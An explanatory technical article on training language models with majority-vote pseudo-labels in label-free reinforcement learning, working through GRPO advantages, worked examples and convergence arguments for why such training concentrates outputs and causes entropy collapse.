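# Majority-vote pseudo-labels in label-free reinforcement learning and entropy collapse in reasoning models

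## How is a model trained on its own majority vote?

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several solutions to a problem, a program scores each one, and an update makes the high-scoring solutions more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. The score normally depends on an answer key. Label-free reinforcement learning works without the key, and its best-known version uses a vote instead. The model attempts the same problem dozens of times, and the training program takes the most frequent final answer as the label and rewards the attempts that match it.

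Accuracy often rises without anyone supplying correct answers, but in many runs the model's outputs also become less varied. In the extreme case, which researchers call entropy collapse, entropy (a measure of uncertainty) falls to near zero during training, and the model then hardly explores alternatives.

### Why do without reference answers?

Developers first trained chat models with reinforcement learning on human ratings, in which people marked the better of two replies. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the ratings with an automatic check, as Fu, Lin and colleagues explain in *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026). For a mathematics problem, the checker compares the final answer with the reference answer, or gold label, and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a programming problem, it may run the code. The check usually covers only the end result, so a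 solution with a faulty step still earns a 1 if its final answer is correct.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes producing gold labels as a bottleneck that gets worse as models improve. Better models need harder problems, which take more expert labour to label. In fields where a model matches the experts, reliable answers may not be available at all.

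He and colleagues sort the substitutes for gold labels by where the reward comes from. External methods use something outside the model, such as the next words of an unlabelled text, or a task whose solutions are easier to check than to find. Intrinsic methods use only the model's own behaviour. Some reward the model's confidence, measured from the probabilities it assigns to its own words. Others, including majority voting, reward agreement between separate attempts. Majority voting relies on the assumption that answers on which many attempts agree tend to be correct. It also needs answers that a program can compare, so it suits mathematics but not most open-ended writing.

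### From pseudo-labels to voting

Training a model on its own guesses is an older idea than reasoning models. *Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013) trained a network to classify images of handwritten digits, only a few of which had labels. For each unlabelled image, Lee treated the class the network rated most probable as the true label, and recomputed it at every update. The unlabelled images had zero weight in training at first, and Lee increased it gradually because too much weight disturbed learning from the true labels. The test error rate fell from 8.57% to 5.03% with 600 labelled images, and from 21.89% to 16.15% with 100.

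Lee also attributed the method's success to entropy minimisation, since training on the top guess pushes the network's output towards certainty. The measured entropy of its predictions fell from 0.0349 to 0.0067 on the unlabelled images and from 0.0317 to 0.0114 on the test images. For digits this is harmless and probably helpful, because each image has one right class and there is no line of reasoning to preserve. The network also trained on true labels throughout, which helped keep its predictions correct in a way that label-free reinforcement learning cannot.

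Majority voting was first used with language models to improve their answers without any training. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 solutions to each question and returned the most frequent final answer. They reasoned that a hard problem can usually be solved in several ways that lead to the same correct answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different answers. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Google's PaLM-540B model scored 56.5% when it wrote one solution by always choosing the most likely next word (greedy decoding), and 74.4% with majority voting. Weighting each vote by the model's length-adjusted probability for the solution gave 74.1%, about the same as a plain count. A weaker model, UL2-20B, gained much less, going from 4.1% to 7.3%.

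Self-consistency doesn't change the model, so every new question requires another 40 samples. An obvious next step is to train the model on the majority vote, with the aim of needing only one sample per question. In 2022, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on its own solutions that agreed with the majority. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) then turned the vote into a reward for reinforcement learning. The name stands for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning and refers to the intended setting, in which a model adapts to test problems as it encounters them. TTRL remains a standard baseline. For example, *SelectTTRL* (Li, Yue and Gao, 2026) changes which problems enter training but keeps the TTRL step the same.

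### One step of TTRL

In each step, the current version of the model generates N complete solutions, or rollouts, to a problem. Zuo and colleagues used N = 64, with a sampling temperature (the setting that controls randomness) of 0.6 for most models and 1.0 for the Qwen2.5-Math models and models already trained to reason at length. A small program then extracts the final answer $a_j$ from each rollout for the vote, ignoring the rest of the text.

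The most frequent answer becomes the pseudo-label $\hat a$:

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{a_j = a\}$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the votes for each candidate. The "majority" answer is the one with more votes than any other, even if it has far less than half of them. On AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems, one untrained model's most frequent answer accounted for only 16.6% of its predictions.

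Each rollout now receives a reward by comparison with the pseudo-label:

$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_i = \hat a \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose eight rollouts give the answers 12, 12, 12, 15, 15, 9, 20 and 6. The most common answer, 12, becomes the pseudo-label, with a vote share of 3/8. The three rollouts that answered 12 get a reward of 1, and the other five get 0.

The next stage converts rewards into advantages, which say how strongly to push each rollout up or down. TTRL uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) for this, a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, introduced. The earlier standard, PPO, trains a second network, typically about as large as the first, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO saves that expense by comparing the rollouts of one problem with each other:

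$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here G is the number of rollouts in the group. In the example, the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.484. Each rollout that answered 12 gets an advantage of about +1.29, and each of the other five gets about −0.77. If all eight had answered 12, every reward would equal the mean, so every advantage would be zero and the problem would add nothing to the policy gradient.

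Finally the update changes the model's weights. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and GRPO gives every token of a rollout the same advantage. Let $\rho_{i,t}$ be the probability of token t of rollout i under the updated model, divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Each token then contributes the term

$$\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\Big)$$

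The update maximises the average of these terms, taken first over the tokens of each rollout and then over the G rollouts in the group. A positive advantage favours raising the probability of the rollout's tokens, and a negative one favours lowering it. Clipping removes any further gain once a token's probability has moved in the favoured direction by more than a factor of 1 ± ε, where ε is often 0.2. The original GRPO also subtracts a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

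These formulas are the same whether the label is a gold answer or a majority vote. A developer already running GRPO with gold labels can switch to TTRL by replacing the reward function, which means changing about a dozen lines of code. When the vote is wrong, training pushes the model towards the wrong answer.

Zuo and colleagues voted on all 64 rollouts but trained on only 32 of them. More voters make the vote steadier, and each one only requires generating a solution, whereas a rollout used in training must also go through the computationally heavy weight update. Zuo and colleagues report that the smaller training sample reduced computation and still gave strong results. As Li and colleagues spell out, GRPO computes the mean and standard deviation within the training sample, where the vote share can differ a little from the share in the full pool. If the sampling is random, an answer that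 appeared in one rollout out of 64 has only an even chance of entering the update.

The updated model then generates new rollouts, and a majority vote over them produces new labels. This is the main difference from fine-tuning on a fixed set of majority-approved solutions, and it means the labels can improve as the model improves.

### Measuring accuracy

Papers in this literature often report three accuracy measures. Pass@1 is the chance that a single rollout is correct. Researchers estimate it by averaging over several rollouts, and they call the average "avg@16" or "avg@64" for 16 or 64 rollouts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k rollouts is correct. Maj@k is the chance that the majority answer of k rollouts is correct.

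| Gold label | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@8 | maj@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 1 | 1 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1 | 0 |

The pass@2 column gives the chance that at least one of two rollouts picked at random from the eight is correct. In the lower row, the model can produce the right answer, but the majority answer is still wrong.

At large k, pass@k reflects solutions that are too rare to affect pass@1 much. If each rollout succeeds with probability s, then n independent rollouts contain at least one success with probability $1-(1-s)^n$. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula. A success rate of 1% per rollout gives a 47% chance of at least one success in 64 tries and a 92% chance in 256. If that rate fell from 1% to nearly zero, pass@1 would fall by about one point and pass@256 would fall from 92% to nearly zero.

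Training can also raise maj@k without raising pass@k. *DeepSeekMath* found this when it tested its model on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems, before and after reinforcement learning. It interpreted the result to mean that training had made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, and had added little underlying ability. That run used a reward model trained with the help of known answers, so the pattern is not unique to voting.

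### What TTRL achieved in 2025

Zuo and colleagues applied TTRL to each benchmark separately, training on the test questions without their answers and then measuring pass@1 on the same questions. AIME 2024, AMC and MATH-500 are mathematics benchmarks, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions. The figures are pass@1 percentages before and after training.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
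|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B (non-thinking mode) | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

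The gains are large in mathematics and small in science, and one score fell. Earlier specialisation seems to have mattered more than size, since the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model finished well ahead of the 32-billion-parameter general model. Results for other models were more mixed. DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, which had already learned long-form reasoning, rose from 51.7 to 69.2 on AIME, while Mistral-Nemo-Instruct fell from 0.8 to 0.

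PRIME-RL's *TTRL* (2025), the code repository for the method, lists three repeat runs on AIME 2024 with greedy scores of 43.3, 43.3 and 46.7. The benchmark has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points when the model gives a single greedy answer per problem. The scores therefore differ by at most one problem, which suggests the result is at least repeatable on that benchmark.

Training on majority-vote labels can make a model's single answers more accurate than the starting model's majority vote, which is surprising because the model learns only from its own votes. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average accuracy of a single rollout after training (avg@64) exceeded the untrained model's majority-vote accuracy over 64 samples (maj@64) on every benchmark tested. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AMC, the final avg@16 beat the initial maj@16 by more than 20 points. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to labels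 that improved during training, since maj@16 also rose and later updates therefore used better labels than the starting model could have provided. On MATH-500, the 7B model's learning curve also ran close to that of a comparison run trained on the same test questions with gold labels.

It is harder to tell how much of this gain comes from better reasoning. Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 by difficulty and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each level separately. Accuracy rose by 45.4 points on the easiest level and 16.8 on the hardest. On the easiest level, average solution length fell from 2,339 tokens to 624, with a limit of 3,072. A model that reaches the limit before giving an answer scores nothing, even on a problem it could have solved, so part of the gain may come simply from finishing. But training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark also raised its scores on the others, so some of the improvement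 carried over to other questions.

### Three kinds of diversity

Statements that training "reduces diversity" can refer to different quantities. Most papers plot token entropy. At each position in a rollout the model has a probability $p(v)$ for every possible next token v, and the entropy at that position is

$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v)\log p(v)$$

The entropy H of the model's next-token distribution is zero when one token is certain and largest when all tokens are equally likely. Token entropy is the average of H over all positions and rollouts.

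Answer entropy uses the same formula but replaces $p(v)$ with the share of rollouts that gave each final answer to a problem. The eight answers in the worked example have an answer entropy of 1.49, using natural logarithms. It would be 0 if all eight were the same and 2.08 if all eight were different.

Diversity of reasoning is variation in how rollouts reach their answers. To sum the first 20 odd numbers, for example, one rollout might add them in pairs, another might recall that the first n odd numbers sum to n², and a third might build up squares in a diagram. All three reach 400, so answer entropy is zero even though the reasoning differs. Conversely, eight rollouts that all use the n² rule could produce eight different answers if each makes a different arithmetic error.

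Token entropy and answer entropy can move in opposite directions. Wu and colleagues sampled 32 solutions per problem from several models before and after reinforcement learning with gold rewards. For ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for unusually long, average token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 while answer entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66. For DAPO-32B, token entropy rose from 0.18 to 0.29 while answer entropy fell from 1.61 to 0.61. Both models reached more uniform answers even though their word choices became less predictable. Their accuracy also rose, by about 11 and 18 points respectively, and higher accuracy naturally concentrates answers to some extent when a problem has one right answer. Other models in the comparison lost both kinds of entropy.

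A fall in token entropy can mislead in the opposite direction. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates the tokens that set out a plan from the far more numerous tokens that carry it out, such as the digits of a calculation, which dominate the average. In its runs, token entropy fell while the variety of plans, measured as "semantic entropy", increased. Fu and colleagues add that high token entropy may not be useful either, since a model can spread its probability over many plausible tokens that all lead to wrong solutions.

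Of the three, diversity of reasoning takes the most work to measure, because a person or a model has to judge whether two solutions use the same approach. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) collects up to 32 correct solutions to each AIME 2024 problem and has another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judge which of them share a strategy. The score is the number of distinct strategies, so it depends on how finely the judge divides strategies and on how many correct solutions there are. To control for the number of solutions, Fu and colleagues compare models on equal numbers of correct solutions to problems that both models can solve. They keep this count separate from pass@32, which can rise just because each attempt has become more accurate.

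## What does one update do to a correct answer that few samples reach?

TTRL compares only final answers, so the effect of one update on a solution depends on whether its answer won the vote and how large the winning share was. If a correct answer loses the vote, every rollout that reached it gets a negative advantage. A rollout that reaches the winning answer through unusual reasoning gets the same positive advantage as the other winners. The update therefore penalizes a rare solution only in the first case, though papers on entropy collapse often describe both cases as the vote working against rare solutions.

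### From vote share to advantage

Let v be the vote share among the rollouts used in the update. A fraction v of the rewards are 1 and the rest are 0, so the mean is v and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{v(1-v)}$. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, put these values into the GRPO formula:

$$A_i = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1-v}{\sqrt{v(1-v)}} = \sqrt{\dfrac{1-v}{v}} & \text{if } a_i = \hat a \\[2ex] \dfrac{-v}{\sqrt{v(1-v)}} = -\sqrt{\dfrac{v}{1-v}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

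The two advantages always multiply to −1, so one is large when the other is small. If 80% of the rollouts agree, each of them gets +0.5 and each dissenter gets −2. If only 20% agree, each of them gets +2 and each dissenter gets −0.5. The advantages sum to zero across the group.

The formula doesn't include the number of votes for any particular minority answer, so a runner-up that fell one vote short gets the same advantage per rollout as an answer that came up once.

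### Sixteen rollouts under two labels

Suppose 9 of 16 rollouts give the same wrong answer, 4 give the correct one, and the other 3 each give a different wrong answer. The vote share is 9/16. With a gold label, the rewarded share would be 4/16 instead.

| Answer | Rollouts | Advantage with the vote | Advantage with the gold label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong majority | 9 | +0.88 | −0.58 |
| Correct | 4 | −1.13 | +1.73 |
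| Other wrong answers | 1 each | −1.13 | −0.58 |

With the vote, each correct rollout gets the same advantage as a wrong answer that appears only once, which is −1.13. But there are four correct rollouts, so together they get −4.54 of the group's −7.94 in negative advantage. Penalizing the correct answer more than each one-off mistake is backwards, because an answer that four rollouts agree on is more likely to be right than one that appears once.

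*TRUER* (2026) gives a similar example with 32 rollouts, of which 18 share a wrong answer, 10 are correct and 4 are scattered across other answers. The vote share is again 56.25%, so the advantages are again +0.88 and −1.13. Sampling more rollouts doesn't help the correct answer if the proportions stay the same.

How an update changes a solution's probability depends on both its advantage and what it shares with the other rollouts. Every token in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage, so if all 16 solutions open with the same step, the positive and negative updates to that step nearly cancel (exactly, if the solutions have equal length). The penalty on the correct solutions therefore acts mainly on the choices where they differ from the rest. Other problems in the batch also update the same weights and may counteract this penalty.

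Penalizing the stray mistakes frees some probability, but the correct answer may get little of it. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025), a study of training with verifiable rewards, reports that lowering the probability of an incorrect response can raise that of correct ones, but the response that greedy decoding would choose gains most. In the example, that response probably gives the wrong majority answer.

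*SIMIT* (2026), a paper on vision-language models, proves that when the majority answer is wrong, training leaves the correct answer less probable than it was at the start. The proof assumes an idealised setting in which training exactly maximises the majority reward minus a penalty for drifting from a fixed starting model. Repeating this optimisation against the same starting model gives the same distribution again, so the result doesn't establish that the model will go on to collapse. That depends on how successive updates interact.

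### Do the penalties diverge?

When 15 of 16 rollouts agree and one gives a different answer, the majority vote gives that one an advantage of −3.87, the lowest possible in a group of 16, and each of the others +0.26. If only the differing answer is correct, a gold label would give its rollout +3.87, the highest possible, and each of the others −0.26.

Chen and colleagues take this further. As v approaches 1, they write, the advantage of agreeing rollouts goes to zero while dissenters incur "diverging penalties", which suppress exploration and drive entropy collapse. The formula does have that limit, but a real group can't reach it. With G rollouts, the largest vote share that leaves anyone to penalise is (G−1)/G, and the penalty there is

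$$\sqrt{\frac{(G-1)/G}{1/G}} = \sqrt{G-1}$$

The maximum is 2.65 for the groups of 8 rollouts that Chen and colleagues used in their experiments, 5.57 for groups of 32, and 7.94 for groups of 64. Some calculations use the sample standard deviation, which divides by G−1 instead of G. This lowers the maximum slightly, to $(G-1)/\sqrt{G}$. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, gives this lower value as 2.47 for a group of 8.

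The penalty per rollout is also a poor guide to the force of the whole update, because a large penalty applies to few rollouts. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the update from one group exactly:

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

Here k is the number of rewarded rollouts. The vector $\bar s_+$ is the average direction in weight space that would make the rewarded rollouts more likely, and $\bar s_-$ is the same for the unrewarded ones. The algebra holds for any rewards of 0 and 1, though Bay and Yearick describe the rollouts as correct and incorrect. When the reward comes from a majority vote, k is the number of rollouts that agree with the majority, and σ equals $\sqrt{v(1-v)}$.

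| Agreeing rollouts out of 16 | Advantage if agreeing | Advantage otherwise | σ | σ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +2.08 | −0.48 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 9 | +0.88 | −1.13 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 16 | 0 | no dissenters | 0 | 0 |

The push is largest when the group splits evenly, and about half as large when only one sample disagrees. Unanimous groups give no gradient, and they become common as the model grows more certain. If it gives one answer 95% of the time, 44% of groups of 16 will be unanimous, and at 99% the figure is 85%. Updates on a problem therefore tend to become fewer and weaker as consensus grows, contrary to what "diverging" suggests.

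The size of the update also depends on the length of the vector $\bar s_+ - \bar s_-$, which may be greater when the dissenting solution consists of improbable tokens. The identity covers only the first step after sampling and leaves out clipping and the drift penalty. Chen and colleagues are right that clipping never reverses the sign of an advantage. Their argument from infinite penalties fails, but their conclusion may still hold, because a bounded penalty that always points the same way could remove a minority answer over many updates.

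Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, worry about the other end of the table, where answers are widely dispersed and a few agreeing rollouts can win the vote. The formula then gives each of those rollouts a large positive advantage. At the 16.6% vote share of the earlier AIME 2024 case, an agreeing rollout gets +2.24 and every other rollout gets −0.45. If the winning answer is wrong, a correct rollout gets only a mild direct penalty, but the update strongly reinforces the wrong answer on very little evidence.

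Training with gold labels would often produce no update on such problems, because when no rollout is correct, every reward is 0 and the group gives no gradient. With a majority vote, a wrong answer becomes the label, and the group gives a gradient unless all its answers are identical. On Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates for Llama-3.1-8B, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of problems would give no gradient with gold labels and eight rollouts, because all eight would be right or all eight wrong. Voting would produce a gradient for many of the all-wrong groups.

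### Leaving out the standard deviation

A variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages are 1−v for rollouts that agree with the majority and −v for the rest. In the main example, each rollout with the wrong majority answer gets +0.44 and each correct rollout gets −0.56. A single disagreeing rollout in a group of 16 gets −0.94, and the penalty never exceeds 1 for any group size.

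*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that leaving out the division by σ shrinks advantages by nearly a factor of 3 in groups of 8, and by up to 10 in groups of 64 to 128. Those figures are for the most lopsided groups, and the factor is only 2 in an evenly split group. A higher learning rate could offset a uniform reduction, but it couldn't restore the relative weight of the lopsided groups. Without the division, the push scales with σ², so a group with one dissenter among 16 gets 23% of the push that an evenly split group gets, compared with 48% in standard GRPO.

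Without the division, the update still makes the correct minority answer less likely, but by a smaller amount in groups that are close to unanimous. Whether the division helps rare correct answers depends on the label. Bay and Yearick simulated training with correct rewards on 6,000 problems, each represented by a single adjustable probability of success. After 150 steps, GRPO had raised the average solve rate on the hardest quarter to 0.99, while the version without the division reached 0.88. The division gives extra weight to lopsided groups, which helped there because the rare answer earned the reward. When a wrong majority supplies the label, the same extra weight makes the rare correct answer even less likely.

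### Minority answers and rare reasoning paths

Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, propose EVOL-RL, which adds a reward for novelty to the majority vote. They argue that voting on its own suppresses the diversity of solutions and "actively punishes correct but non-mainstream reasoning", and that this leads to entropy collapse. The advantage formula supports the claim about punishment only when the unusual reasoning also ends in a minority answer.

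Take the earlier problem of summing the first 20 odd numbers. Suppose that 12 of 16 rollouts add the numbers in pairs and get 400, one builds up squares in a diagram and also gets 400, and three make mistakes. All 13 correct rollouts receive +0.48, whichever method they used. If the diagram rollout had miscounted and answered 380, it would have received −1.73, as would any rollout that added in pairs and answered 380.

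When a problem has one right answer, the vote penalises correct reasoning only if the majority is wrong or the program that compares answers fails to match two forms of the same answer. Otherwise, no correct rollout receives a negative advantage, however unusual its method. The vote still penalises wrong minority answers, which lowers answer entropy, but few people would regret that loss of diversity.

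*CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) separates the two effects more clearly. It criticizes the vote for discarding a correct answer whenever it is in the minority, and for giving the same score to every rollout that matches the majority. Identical scores give the model no incentive to either keep or drop an unusual method.

In the theoretical appendix to EVOL-RL, Zhou and colleagues similarly prove that if the reward is 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise, every way of spreading probability over the correct solutions is equally good. A model that always uses one method scores as well as one that uses ten. The same proof applies to the solutions that reach the majority answer when the majority label is fixed.

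With a drift penalty, the objective preserves the existing balance between methods. The formula that He and colleagues use for the ideal result of training on a fixed majority label multiplies the probability of every rollout that matches the label by the same factor. So a method that the model used one eighth as often as another would still be one eighth as common afterwards. If rare methods disappear in practice, the cause must be how training samples solutions and updates the weights.

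### How an equally rewarded path can lose ground

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, offer an explanation based on sampling. They study gold rewards, but their argument needs only a set of solutions that all earn the same positive advantage $A^+$. A common method appears in more rollouts, so it receives more pushes. For two rewarded methods $y_1$ and $y_2$, of which $y_1$ is the more common, they derive the expected change in the log of the probability ratio over one update:

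$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta \log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}\right] = \eta\,A^+K\,\big(\pi(y_1)-\pi(y_2)\big) > 0$$

Here π is the model's probability of using a method, K is the number of rollouts and η is the effective learning rate. The gap widens in expectation, and faster when it is already large.

In the 16-rollout example, suppose that eight of the nine majority rollouts use one method and the ninth uses another. Each of the nine gets an advantage of +0.88, so the common method receives a total of +7.06 and the rare one +0.88. Treat every method or answer as an option with its own adjustable score, and assume that the model's probabilities match the sample. A gradient step of size 0.1 on the group average then raises the common method from 50% to 51.5% and lowers the correct minority answer from 25% to 24.0%. The rare method also falls, from 6.25% to 6.19%, despite its positive advantage.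 Because probabilities must sum to one, the common method's gain lowers the rare method's probability by more than the rare method's own reward raises it.

A method that doesn't appear in the group has no positive push to offset that loss. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often this happens. Let μ be the chance that a rollout is correct and τ the chance that it is correct and uses a particular rare method. The probability that a group of N rollouts produces a gradient but doesn't include the rare method is

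$$(1-\tau)^N-(\mu-\tau)^N-(1-\mu)^N$$

If a model solves a problem 56% of the time, including 2% of the time with a rare method, the probability that an update happens without the rare method being sampled is 47% with two rollouts, 84% with eight, 72% with 16 and 27% with 64. Very small groups are often unanimous, so they produce no update, while large groups usually include the rare method. The usual group sizes of 8 and 16 do worst in this example. Plyusov and colleagues also show that one update can raise the total probability of correct solutions while lowering the probability of the correct solutions that weren't sampled.

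These derivations treat solutions as separate options, but in a language model, solutions share words, early steps and weights, so training on one may also make another more likely. Like Lochab and colleagues, *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) reports that training rarely reinforces low-probability correct solutions and that the GRPO objective doesn't inherently favour likely ones. Both place the cause outside the reward, but *Rewarding the Unlikely* attributes the effect to biases in the optimiser, whereas Lochab and colleagues emphasise sampling.

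Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, looked for the point in a solution at which trained models lose alternative methods. They found that training changed token probabilities 11 to 16 times more before the first arithmetic operation than during the later reasoning. When they supplied the opening of a solution that the PPO-trained model rarely began by itself, the rate at which it completed such solutions rose from 0.018 to 0.212. The model could still carry out many of the neglected methods but had largely stopped starting them. The training used verifiable rewards, not majority votes.

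## Why does repeated voting concentrate the model's output?

One update makes the majority answer a little more likely. The next vote uses samples from the updated model, so the same answer will probably win again. He et al. prove that, under certain assumptions, the probability of the majority answer approaches 1 as this process repeats. Their proof covers only final answers, so explaining why lines of reasoning disappear or why token entropy falls requires further arguments about how gradient updates behave.

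### One full step

He and colleagues begin with a standard objective that trades reward against change:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here y is a complete solution, and r(y) is 1 if it gives the majority answer and 0 otherwise. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new model π has moved from the old model π₀, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. This is the drift penalty from the original GRPO, written for whole solutions.

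The best possible π has a simple form, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines. Treat the probability of each solution as a free variable, add a multiplier λ to make the probabilities sum to one, and set the derivative to zero:

$$r(y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+1\right)+\lambda=0
\quad\Longrightarrow\quad
\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

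Each solution that gives the majority answer gains a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ relative to every other solution. If p is the total probability of the majority answer, then

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

So one full step multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. It doesn't matter whether the answer is right.

Suppose β = 1, the majority answer is wrong and has probability 0.40, the correct answer has probability 0.30, and three other wrong answers have probability 0.10 each. The odds of the majority answer start at 0.40/0.60 and grow by a factor of 2.72 with each step.

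| Full steps | Majority answer | Correct answer | pass@16 | Answer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 99.7% | 1.42 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 95.6% | 1.09 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 75.6% | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 43.2% | 0.34 |

Pass@16 barely changes at first, because 16 attempts are usually enough to find an answer that comes up 18% of the time. It drops later, once the correct answer has become rare. If the answer that started at 40% had been correct, the same three steps would have raised pass@1 from 40% to 93%.

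### Where the penalty is anchored

The steps compound only because He and colleagues measure drift from the current model, which changes each round. With a fixed reference model, as in *SIMIT*'s proof, the majority answer's probability would stay at 0.64. Three rounds at β = 1 that each measure drift from the current model give the same distribution as one round at β = 1/3 that measures it from the starting model. Updating the reference model each round therefore has the same effect as weakening the penalty as training goes on.

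A fixed anchor helps protect minority answers only if β is large. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested values of β from 0.001 to 0.3. With rewards of 0 and 1, one full step multiplies the majority answer's odds by 28 when β is 0.3, and by about 70 billion when β is 0.04. At the lower end of the tested range, a single full step would put almost all the probability on the majority answer. In real training, however, each gradient update covers only part of a full step, so the speed of concentration depends mostly on how far each update goes.

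### The convergence theorem

Theorem 1 of He and colleagues has two assumptions. The majority answer must stay the same throughout training, and its probability must rise at every step. The theorem then has two conclusions: the probability of the majority answer converges to 1 geometrically, with the remaining probability shrinking by a factor of $e^{-1/\beta}$ per step, and the model converges to

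$$\lim_{k\to\infty}\pi^{(k)}(y)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\sum_{y'\text{ with the majority answer}}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')} & \text{if } y \text{ gives the majority answer}\\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model.

The second assumption is too weak for this. A probability that goes 0.40, 0.50, 0.55, 0.575 and so on, with each gain half the previous one, rises at every step and never gets past 0.60. The proof in the appendix quietly uses something stronger. It supposes that each update covers a fraction $\eta_k$ of the distance from the current probability to the full-step optimum, and that this fraction never drops below some positive minimum. Writing α for $e^{1/\beta}$ and ε for the probability of all other answers together, the proof obtains

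$$\varepsilon_{k+1}=\varepsilon_k\left(1-\eta_k\,\frac{(\alpha-1)\,p_k}{1+(\alpha-1)\,p_k}\right)$$

If $\eta_k$ has a positive minimum, this does force ε to zero. One inequality in the published proof is reversed, because it bounds the shrinkage early in training by the faster shrinkage that holds only near the end. Substituting the starting value of p gives a valid bound, since p never falls below it. In the worked example, if every update covers at least a tenth of the distance, ε shrinks by at least 4.1% per step.

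The stated rate, a factor of $e^{-1/\beta}$ per step (0.37 for β = 1), also requires full steps and holds only near the limit. Even with full steps, ε in the worked example falls from 0.60 to 0.36, 0.17 and then 0.07, by factors of 0.59, 0.47 and 0.41.

There may be no positive minimum to the fraction of the distance that each update covers, because updates weaken as consensus grows and unanimous groups produce none. In a simple model with two answers, each with its own adjustable score, plain GRPO updates cover an ever smaller fraction of the distance. The remaining probability then falls roughly in proportion to 1/k² after k steps, so it still approaches zero, but much more slowly than in a geometric decline.

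He and colleagues' own test looks closer to the geometric case. They trained a model separately on each of four MATH-500 problems, with 1,024 rollouts per vote. The majority answer's share of the rollouts started at 7–15%, rose at each of the first ten steps, and reached 98.5–99.8% by step 50. From step 20 to step 50, the combined share of all other answers shrank by 8–12% per step on average, depending on the problem. The optimiser may explain the difference from the simple model. Developers typically train language models with AdamW, which partly offsets the shrinking of the gradients by rescaling each update according to their recent size.

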